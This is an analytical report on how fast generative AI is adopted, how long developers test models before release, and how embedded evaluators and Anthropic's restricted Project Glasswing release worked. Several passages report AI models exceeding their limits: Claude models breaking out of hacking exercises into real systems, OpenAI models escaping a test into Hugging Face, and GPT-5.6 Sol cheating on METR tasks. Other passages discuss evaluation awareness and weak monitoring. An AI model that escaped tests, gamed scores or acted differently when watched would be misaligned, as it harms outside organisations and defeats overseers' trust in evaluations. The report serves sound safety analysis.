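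Other surveys of AI use at work differ on whether it is rising. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* compares three of them and finds that two show continued growth towards 50 per cent while one shows a fall. It also covers a survey of senior executives in seven countries between May and July 2026, in which firms in most of the countries expected to use generative AI less in three years. Executives may be poor forecasters, but the survey is a reason not to assume that use will keep growing at its past rate.

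Many people who use generative AI do not use it every day, though estimates of daily use vary between surveys. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, nearly 90 per cent of users use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day. In Pew's survey, about half of chatbot users reported using one at least once a day.

The best-known figure is that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated in early February 2023 that the chatbot had reached 100 million monthly users in January. They relied on data from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic, rather than on OpenAI's own records. Traffic data can count one person twice, on a phone and on a laptop, and they include people who looked once out of curiosity. OpenAI announced 100 million *weekly* users in November 2023, a year after the launch, and 800 million in October 2025. In the United States,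 44 per cent of adults, or more than 100 million people, used ChatGPT by February 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues. The share was 18 per cent in July 2023.

### Compared with PCs and the internet

Bick and colleagues modelled their question on one the Census Bureau asked about computers from 1984 to 2003. Esposito and Zhang use this to compare three technologies at the same age, counting from the first mass-market PCs in 1977, the commercial internet in 1995 and GPT-2 in 2019.

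| Years since first product | Computer at work | Internet at work | Generative AI at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 16% (1997) | – |
| 5 | – | 26% (2000) | 33% (2024) |
| 6–7 | 25% (1984) | 42% (2001) | 45% (2026) |
| 12 | 37% (1989) | – | – |
| 16 | 46% (1993) | – | – |
| 26 | 56% (2003) | – | – |

By this count, AI has spread at work about as fast as the internet and much faster than the PC, which took 16 years to reach the level AI reached in seven. The result at home is similar. About 39 to 45 per cent of adults used generative AI in its fifth and sixth years. Internet access reached that share of households in year five, PCs in year 22 and electricity in year 26.

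GPT-2 is a doubtful first product here too, and a later starting point makes AI's spread look faster. If we count from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, AI reached 45 per cent of workers in three and a half years. The internet was at between 16 and 26 per cent after the same time. If we count from the release of the GPT-3 programming interface in June 2020, AI took six years to reach 45 per cent, and the internet was at 42 per cent after six. AI has therefore spread faster than the PC, and at least as fast as the internet, on any reasonable choice of dates. The internet figures contain an odd jump of 16 percentage points between 2000 and 2001, so small differences between AI and the internet mean little.

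AI chatbots spread quickly partly because they run on computers and internet connections that people already have. A clerk in 1984 could not use a computer until the employer had bought one, and the internet then needed cables and modems. Chatbots are also often free to try.

### Hours and depth

Counting users gives the same weight to a clerk who typed at a computer all day in 1993 and a clerk who asks ChatGPT for one email a week. Narayanan and Kapoor made this objection in 2025, noting that about 40 per cent of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024 but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. A comparison that took account of hours of use and the high price of early PCs might show AI spreading more slowly than the PC did, which would support the case for slow change in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

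Later data support much of this. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they regularly used AI for. They found that adoption was "widespread but shallow". More than 80 per cent of occupations had adoption rates above 20 per cent, but only about 15 per cent of occupations, and no individual task, had rates above 70 per cent. The average time users spent with AI at work did not rise between November 2024 and May 2026.

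Total use can grow even when hours per user stay flat. Over those eighteen months the share of workers using AI rose from 31 to 45 per cent, so if the average user's hours stayed the same, total hours rose by about 46 per cent. The flat average may also hide heavier use by experienced users. If newcomers used AI half as much as the original users had in 2024, the original users must have increased their hours by more than a fifth for the average to stay the same.

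There is some direct evidence that adoption spreads first and heavier use follows. Bick and colleagues found that people with more experience of generative AI use it for more of their tasks. They suggest that workers make a one-off effort to learn the tool for something obviously useful, and then try it on other tasks. They also treat their adoption figures as a lower bound, because people may not notice the AI inside other software, such as automatic writing suggestions.

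Hours of use are also becoming a worse measure. A person who spends ten minutes instructing an AI agent, which then works alone for three hours, would probably report ten minutes of use.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the forecast that advanced AI will spread slowly, and specifically that worries about safety will keep people from using it for decades. Today's surveys cannot settle what people will do with much stronger systems. They do show that the number of people using AI has not grown slowly by the standards of earlier technologies, but that AI has not become a large part of most people's work, as the figure of 100 million users might suggest.

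In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues called AI transformative and expected highly capable models to remain widely available. Their view of the pace had not changed, but they criticised people who only point out bottlenecks, arguing that bottlenecks should be studied and sometimes widened.

### Medicine and other slow sectors

Kapoor and colleagues use drug development as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They ask whether trials could be made faster and more efficient, for instance by doing some testing in computer simulations. Unless trials change, a better model gives researchers more candidate drugs but doesn't get many of them to patients sooner.

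Everyday medical work is slow to change too. No worker in the survey by Bick and colleagues reported using generative AI to measure patients' vital signs and other physical attributes, collect specimens, or assist in medical procedures. About 10 per cent of licensed practical nurses used it for any part of their jobs. These zeros are imprecise, because the researchers included tasks with as few as 20 responses, and 20 people all answering no is compatible with a true rate as high as 14 per cent. Still, the pattern makes sense because much of this work is physical, and the researchers add that liability may discourage the use of AI where care or safety is at stake.

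Patients face none of these obstacles. In Pew's survey, 20 per cent of US adults said they used chatbots to get medical advice. A hospital can spend years deciding whether its staff may consult an AI system about a diagnosis, while its patients can already consult one themselves. The institutions that slow the adoption of AI in medicine do so partly to protect patients, but they have little influence over what people ask chatbots at home.

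Adoption can also be slow in offices. Only 8 per cent of receptionists and information clerks used generative AI at work, although earlier research had predicted that clerical jobs would be among the most affected. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules and modest technical skills may explain the difference.

Computer and information research scientists, at 87 per cent, and information security analysts, at 85 per cent, are at the other end of the scale. The national average of 45 per cent therefore understates AI use in two occupations that matter a great deal for safety, because their members help to build new AI systems and defend computer networks. Slow adoption overall is little reassurance about a particular danger unless adoption is also slow in the jobs that bear on it.

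### A new model reaches existing users at once

ChatGPT took years to gain its users, but OpenAI can release each new model directly to them. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it made the model the default for both free and paying users and began the rollout that day. As with Google's switch to neural translation in 2016, users did not have to install anything or decide to adopt the new system.

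A company can also add AI to a product that people use for other reasons. About 60 per cent of US adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, compared with 49 per cent who use chatbots. At least one adult in ten therefore reads AI summaries without using a chatbot.

Adding a capability to a product people already use removes most of the delay in reaching them. It took a little over three years for 44 per cent of US adults to be using ChatGPT. If OpenAI adds a capability to ChatGPT today and opens it to everyone, the same share will have access in about a day, whether or not they use it.

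The lag is longer when measured by how many people actually use the technology. OpenAI had sold models that reason at length since September 2024, but Sam Altman said in August 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of free users had been using them on a given day. Most people had not looked for the option. GPT-5 could switch to longer reasoning by itself, and within days of its release the share was 7 per cent. OpenAI's default settings had more effect on use than eleven months of availability.

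A calculation with invented numbers shows how this affects the time available for repairs. A new model has a fault that harms one user in 100,000 each week. The company notices the fault after ten cases and then needs a week to repair it.

| | New product | Update to an established product |
|---|---|---|
| Users on release | 1 million | 100 million |
| Cases per week | 10 | 1,000 |
| Time until the company notices | 1 week | Under 2 hours |
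| Time to repair | 1 week | 1 week |
| People harmed before the repair | 20 | 1,010 |

With a hundred times as many users, a company notices a fault sooner, but the repair still takes a week, and in that week the fault harms a thousand people instead of ten. If ten people are harmed before the company notices in either case, the engineers would have to finish the repair in under two hours to keep the total at 20.

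The result depends heavily on how many people try the new ability. If only one user in twenty tries it in the first weeks, the established product has 50 cases a week, and the total falls from 1,010 to 60. The company can get a similar effect deliberately with a staged rollout, which starts with a small share of users. If it started with one user in a hundred, the update would begin with a million people, the same number as the new product.

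Faults that users cannot see are worse than they appear in the table. If a model gives subtly bad financial advice, people may not complain for months, and having 100 million users does not shorten that wait as it would for a visible fault. The company would have needed to find the fault before release.

### Which harms depend on depth

Some harms need only a large number of users, each of whom may use the product lightly. Bad medical advice is one, and unhealthy attachment to a chatbot is another. One US adult in ten uses chatbots for emotional support, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Even if very few of them come to harm, the total can be large, and no employer or hospital has to reorganise anything first. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that AI companions and "AI psychosis" took most observers by surprise. ("AI psychosis"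 is the popular name for delusions that seem to grow out of long conversations with a chatbot.)

Wide use of a technology does not always bring the harms people feared. In the same essay, they note that many people had expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, but this did not happen. The number of users limits how many people a fault can reach, but the harm also depends on whether the technology lets people do something new or only makes it cheaper to do what they already could.

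Deliberate misuse can begin long before mass use, so the average hours of use in the economy are irrelevant to it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which defends the "normal technology" view, relies on slow diffusion in its argument about jobs but on resilience in its argument about misuse. Resilience here means many separate defences spread across society, which the paper favours because attempts to keep a capability out of the wrong hands depend on a single point of control. Slow economic change is therefore not by itself a reason to expect misuse to be slow.

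Job losses depend on deep integration. Esposito and Zhang simulated an economy in which AI becomes 50 per cent more efficient. When the improvement arrived all at once and existing businesses needed time to expand, paid working hours fell immediately by 4.6 per cent. When the same improvement spread over seven years, hours fell by at most about a quarter of a per cent and recovered after roughly seven years, because new products and growing businesses had time to create work while AI removed it.

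Their model has many assumptions, and the evidence on jobs is not yet a good test of it. Up to March 2026, industries more exposed to language models had not clearly lost more jobs than others. Esposito and Zhang point out that slow diffusion would produce this result, but so would AI having no effect on employment. Still, the simulation shows why the speed of integration matters to governments. In the slow version, fewer workers lose out at any one time, and retraining schemes have years to reach them.

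Other harms of this kind come from dependence. A hospital whose staff occasionally ask a chatbot to improve a letter can easily stop using it. But if the hospital has built a model into its scheduling, prescribing and billing, a failure could halt its work, and staff may have forgotten how to do these tasks by hand. Integrating a model this deeply takes money and years of reorganisation, during which managers can run trials and regulators can examine the results.

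Much of the protection that slow integration provides applies only to the first model an organisation installs. A bank may spend two years connecting an AI agent to its payment system, setting its permissions and training staff to supervise it. When the developer releases a new model, the bank can often switch by changing one setting, and the new model then has the permissions that managers granted based on the old model's record. If hundreds of banks use the same developer's models, they could all switch in the same week. A bank can instead stay on the old model until it has repeated its tests on the new one, if the developer keeps the old model available for long enough.

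## Testing a model before release

A bank that switches to a new model by changing one setting relies on the tests the developer ran before release. The developer has to finish those tests within the testing window. Spending more can speed up some of this work, but other parts take about the same number of weeks whatever the budget.

### The work, step by step

Testers first need a stable version of the model, which they cannot get until the training team stops making changes. Developers often let them begin earlier by giving them *checkpoints*, snapshots of the model saved during training, but the results then describe a model that customers may never use. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that a former OpenAI employee called this bad practice, though OpenAI maintained that its checkpoints were almost identical to the final models.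 Even after release, two versions of a model can be in use under the same name. When OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT in August 2026, users of its programming tool Codex stayed on the July version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

Some testers also need the model without its safeguards. A model on sale may refuse to help with a cyberattack, and testers who see only refusals cannot tell what a user might get from it after breaking the safeguards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, and let it read the raw *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem. Making a version without safeguards takes staff and some computing. A company can sign the contracts and set up secure computers before the model exists, so providing this access need not take up much of the window before release.

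Setting up a test in a hurry is risky. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with the safeguards off and internet access deliberately left on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In four other cases, Claude models broke into outside companies' real systems because someone had mistakenly connected a supposedly sealed test to the internet.

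The next job is *elicitation*, getting the model to show its full ability. A model's score depends on its instructions, its tools and how long it may work, so a careless test can make a capable model look harmless. More staff and computing power allow more attempts at once, but testers also need time to learn from each failure before they choose the next attempt. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, expected that more elicitation would have produced higher scores. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve company policies, of which seven included full elicitation and nine covered when or how often to test.

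Testers must still judge what a result means, however much computing power they have. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The higher figure was beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

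Automated tests benefit most from extra computing power, because a company can run thousands at once. AI can also read the results. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic looked for tests in which Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. An earlier, quicker search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained the fourth break-in. People still have to write new tests when models outgrow the old ones. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that by August 2026 Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI could automate AI research had saturated, meaning that models did too well on them to be told apart.

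A company can hire more experts to cover more ground at once in red-teaming, but few people know enough about viruses or industrial control systems, and those who do need time to learn how a new model behaves. METR's *Updates* describes one exercise in which a staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI also asks experts to try realistic tasks rather than attack safeguards. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how biology specialists worked through their own scenarios with a version of GPT-5 that answered every request, and then judged how far it would help a novice.

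Trials with human participants are the slowest step, because researchers have to recruit people, train them and wait for experiments to finish. Their results can also contradict those of quicker tests. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for producing a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, about 54 per cent of the AI group would have.) But in another trial, in which 153 people did real laboratory work, AI made no significant difference to whether they completed several stages of it. That trial used models from mid-2025, which have since been replaced by stronger ones. A company with a release date may therefore have to rely on trials of an older model and argue that the new one is not very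 different.

Engineers need to fix the faults that testers find. Adding a filter around the model may take days, but retraining takes longer and can change behaviour that had already passed testing. The final version then needs to be tested again. Automated tests can be repeated quickly, but expert and human trials would take almost as long as they did the first time. Companies shorten this step by comparing the new model with one they have already assessed. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, part of the case for low risk is that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

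A hypothetical schedule shows how much a company can gain by spending more. Suppose the company does the steps one after another, then doubles its staff and gets ten times as much computing power.

| Step | Working days at first | With more staff and computing |
|---|---|---|
| Stable version and access without safeguards | 5 | 3 |
| Elicitation | 10 | 6 |
| Automated tests | 10 | 1 |
| Expert red-teaming | 15 | 10 |
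| Trial with human participants | 40 | 40 |
| Fixes | 10 | 6 |
| Retest of the final version | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 95 | 67 |

The total falls by less than a third, because the human trial takes 40 days either way. If the company also drops that trial, or reuses an older model's result, the total falls from 95 days to 27. In practice the steps can overlap, which saves more time, but testing that includes the human trial still takes at least 40 days. A company in a hurry therefore has the strongest reason to cut the human trial, even though it best shows what people can do with the model.

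### How long testers have had

The best-known evidence that testing has become shorter is an April 2025 Financial Times report, which cited eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. According to the report, OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023 but gave some testers of o3 only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* put the time at less than a week in some cases. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. More testers might have found them sooner, but a single team with a week would almost certainly have missed them.

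OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is a fair answer for automated tests, but it does not cover the faults that experts find by getting to know a model, or tests that need special training runs. According to The Decoder, the sources also said that OpenAI had fine-tuned (given extra training for a particular purpose) only older, less capable models to see how far they could help with biological weapons. OpenAI answered that no standard required such tests and that it documented its methods openly.

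The stated times for later models are hard to compare, because they cover different people and different parts of the work.

| Model | Release | Stated time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 6 months | Testing as a whole |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week | Some testers' access |
| o3 | April 2025 | Nearly 4 months | From the start of safety testing to release |
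| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 4 weeks | METR's access before release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, restricted | 6 weeks | Use by Anthropic's staff before the announcement |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026, restricted | "Multiple weeks" | OpenAI's search for weaknesses in the safeguards |

The two figures for o3 could both be right. When OpenAI previewed the model in December 2024, it invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access. It also told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. A tester could therefore have had months with some version of o3 and only days with the one that OpenAI released. How well the earlier tests apply to the released model depends on how much the model changed in between.

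For GPT-5, METR had access four weeks before release, a week more than the figure Delaney and colleagues cite. METR had complained of too little time with o3, so its access period probably grew between April and August 2025. OpenAI's announcement gives only "multiple weeks" for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is too vague to compare. Days of access also don't measure how much testing took place. The UK AI Security Institute's 43 runs of Mythos 5 could have taken an afternoon or a month, depending on how many ran at once. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes an assessment that compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its pre-release checkpoints, so some outside testing now covers several stages of a model's development.

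These figures do not show a trend for 2025 and 2026. Testing at OpenAI probably became shorter between GPT-4 and o3, since people involved in it described having less time and doing less thorough work. But "six months to a few days" exaggerates the drop because, like the comparison by Delaney and colleagues, it ‌measures a whole company's effort against individual testers' time. To show a trend, developers would need to publish the same three dates for every model: when outside testers first received any version, when they received the final one, and when it went on general release.

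### What a clean test can prove

Even a long test that finds nothing wrong leaves some risk, and the size of that risk is easy to calculate. Suppose testers run *n* independent trials that resemble real use, and the model fails in none of them. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

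(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent. If people have 100 million conversations a day with the model, up to about 30,000 of these could fail every day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but 10,000 trials are too few to tell. An app can survive 30,000 badly formatted tables a day, but that many answers encouraging suicide would be a disaster.

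Doubling the testing time only halves the bound. If the 10,000 trials took two weeks, six months at the same rate would allow 130,000, and the bound would fall to about 2,300 failures a day. To lower it to one a day, the company would need 300 million clean trials, as many conversations as its users have in three days. With enough computing, a company might manage that for short automated tests, but it could not for expert red-teaming. If all 43 of the UK institute's runs had been clean, the true failure rate in such exercises could still have been about 7 per cent.

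Testers can do better by concentrating on situations where failure is most likely. If their prompts provoke a fault 1,000 times as often as ordinary conversations do, then 10,000 clean trials lower the upper bound on failures in ordinary use from 30,000 a day to 30. This is a good reason to employ skilled red-teamers. But nobody knows the multiplier for a fault that hasn't been found yet. A malicious user may also search for weak points just as skilfully.

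The formula also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. If only 100 of the 10,000 trials are in Swahili, the bound for Swahili speakers is 3 per cent, a hundred times the overall bound. Ten thousand versions of the same question provide much less evidence than 10,000 different ones. And when graders miss a fault, they record the trial as clean.

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a more serious problem. A model that behaved well only during tests could pass any number of them, and 3/n would then describe only its behaviour in tests. METR's main disagreement in its March 2026 review was that this awareness might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A longer testing window helps with this only if testers use the time to make their tests more realistic or to study the model in other ways, such as reading its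 chain of thought.

### What reviewers made of Anthropic's evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are some of the best evidence on what current testing can establish. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of its models up to July. One part covered *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous rating.

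Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that known misalignment would do little harm, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe from several of the remaining kinds of misalignment. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. If models become better at acting covertly, the first claim weakens and the argument depends more on the tests for misalignment and on the controls.

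On 20 October, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as intended. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples Anthropic had left out of the public version.

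Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it did not remove anything. A closer look at the models might have raised or lowered the reviewers' confidence. Their reasoning is still important because a case that rests on a model's limited abilities weakens as models become more capable. METR had relied on similar grounds a year earlier in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), where its agreement depended on limited capabilities and on experience with earlier models.

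Two other reviews relied partly on evidence that was available only after release. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of automating research with catastrophic results. METR agreed with the conclusion in its May 2026 review but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. One problem was a staff survey that included too few people and offered too coarse a choice of answers. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report, but it was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR's reviewers would also have been less confident in their full review of Opus 4.6 without several weeks of public use free of major incidents.

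Public use provides useful evidence about whether a model is safe, but a company can collect it only after release. These reviews suggest that present methods can sometimes show that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, but are much worse at showing that a model capable of causing one would not do so. Another month of testing would allow more of the existing tests but would not provide the methods that are missing.

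### Testing before the model is finished

If there is too little time for testing just before release, outside testers can start earlier. *Embedded evaluators* work inside a developer while it trains and uses its models, with access to internal systems and records. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the London-based testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught several recent incidents, which began much earlier in development. In one of them, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

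Apollo Research adds two reasons for starting early. Some risks depend on how a company runs its models, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use them, and testers cannot learn this from the model alone. And when a model may recognise that it is being tested, its training records can reveal things that its answers do not. Early access also saves time, because evaluators can learn the company's tools, build new tests and try them on an intermediate version, leaving only the final checks for the near-final model. Those checks are still necessary because later training can invalidate earlier results.

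METR had already tried a version of this that did not depend on a release date. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the dangers of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access as its own risk team. Akinai (2026) reported for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that they received company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic gave up any veto over their risk analyses. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions.

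A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with four groups. The terms differ a good deal from group to group.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models, including those from automating AI research | Anthropic can redact confidential information |
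| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with agreed limits on access |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | The first phase covers one training run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
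| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a non-profit laboratory and one of the evaluators, describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but noted that the programme did not meet the chief executive's pledge and that Goodfire's part looked much like contract work.

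OpenAI's new agreement with Apollo Research still improves the rules on publication. Contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025 let outside testers publish only with its written approval. As late as June 2026, its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the new agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. An awkward rule lets Apollo Research publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can tell readers so.

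Redactions can still leave readers with little to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because the details could help other developers advance faster. That concern is legitimate if faster progress is itself a danger, but outsiders then have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations. Under Transluce's agreement, its staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will learn only about released models.

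Better access, including to extensive private data, has already helped METR reach a finding that an outsider would have struggled to reach. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed. A warning this late may still help with the next model, but it can't affect the release of the one it describes.

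Giving evaluators access also cannot make up for methods that don't yet exist. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims before there are settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught their models to do well on those tests. Evaluators who have seen the training data and earlier checkpoints can better judge whether this has happened. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may still achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect what a company decides to train and release.

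## Internal use and restricted access before general release

Testing before release can prevent harm only if the company is willing to delay release when the results are bad. OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 when it announced the model in February 2019. It published only a small version and warned that people could use the full one to mass-produce propaganda or misleading text, according to The Blaze. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. The staged release took almost nine months, which gave researchers time to study the smaller versions and look for signs of misuse.

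Anthropic held back Claude Mythos after the model had found thousands of serious flaws in real software, while OpenAI was guessing at what people might do with GPT-2. The Blaze suggested that readers use the history of GPT-2 to judge Anthropic's warnings about Mythos, but this difference weakens the comparison.

### From internal use to general release

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internal use |
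|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get an early version of Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 26 March | The press reports on the model after a leak | 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, for selected partners only | 42 |
| 22 May | Anthropic publishes the partners' first results | 87 |
| 9 June | General release of Claude Fable 5; partners get Claude Mythos 5 | 105 |

Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally 42 days before announcing it on 7 April, according to the model's system card. The public could first use a model of this class 105 days after internal use began, based on the release date in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). Restricted access officially lasted for the 63 days between the announcement and the public release, but it actually began earlier, because many partners had already been using the model for several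 weeks by then, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

The 105 days measure how long the public waited for this level of ability, not how long Anthropic held back a finished product, because Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model. Part of the wait may have had nothing to do with safety. Anthropic had to train the new model, which it sold at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Computing power was also scarce, which White House officials reportedly gave as one reason for stalling a wider rollout of Mythos, according to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026).

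Anthropic chose to hold the model back, largely because of its hacking ability. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous models, did not require this.

The public first heard of Mythos through a leaked draft announcement, reported by Fortune (2026). In it, Anthropic described the model as far ahead of all others in hacking and said it planned to give defenders early access. By then, staff had been using the model for a month. Soon after the general release in June, a US government order made Anthropic suspend access to both new models from 12 June until the end of the month.

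### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing so that the makers of important software could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) estimates that other companies would need six to 18 months to release one. Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

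The partners ran the model on their own code, on finished programs and on their networks, much as a hired attacker would. Before the launch, the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The maintainers fixed both flaws before Anthropic made them public.

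By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

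Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and for these it published figures for each stage of the work.

| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, nearly all by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Found to be real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
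| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, or 14 per cent. The 530 include some that were reported unchecked at the maintainers' request. If the remaining flags are as accurate as those already checked, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, of which about 2 per cent had been patched.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number. Many maintainers are volunteers, some were already overwhelmed by worthless AI-written bug reports, and a few asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Some patches also appear without a public notice, so the count is probably too low. Companies that could repair their own code did so much faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could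 buy. A model that is better at finding flaws does little to relieve the shortage of people to check and repair code.

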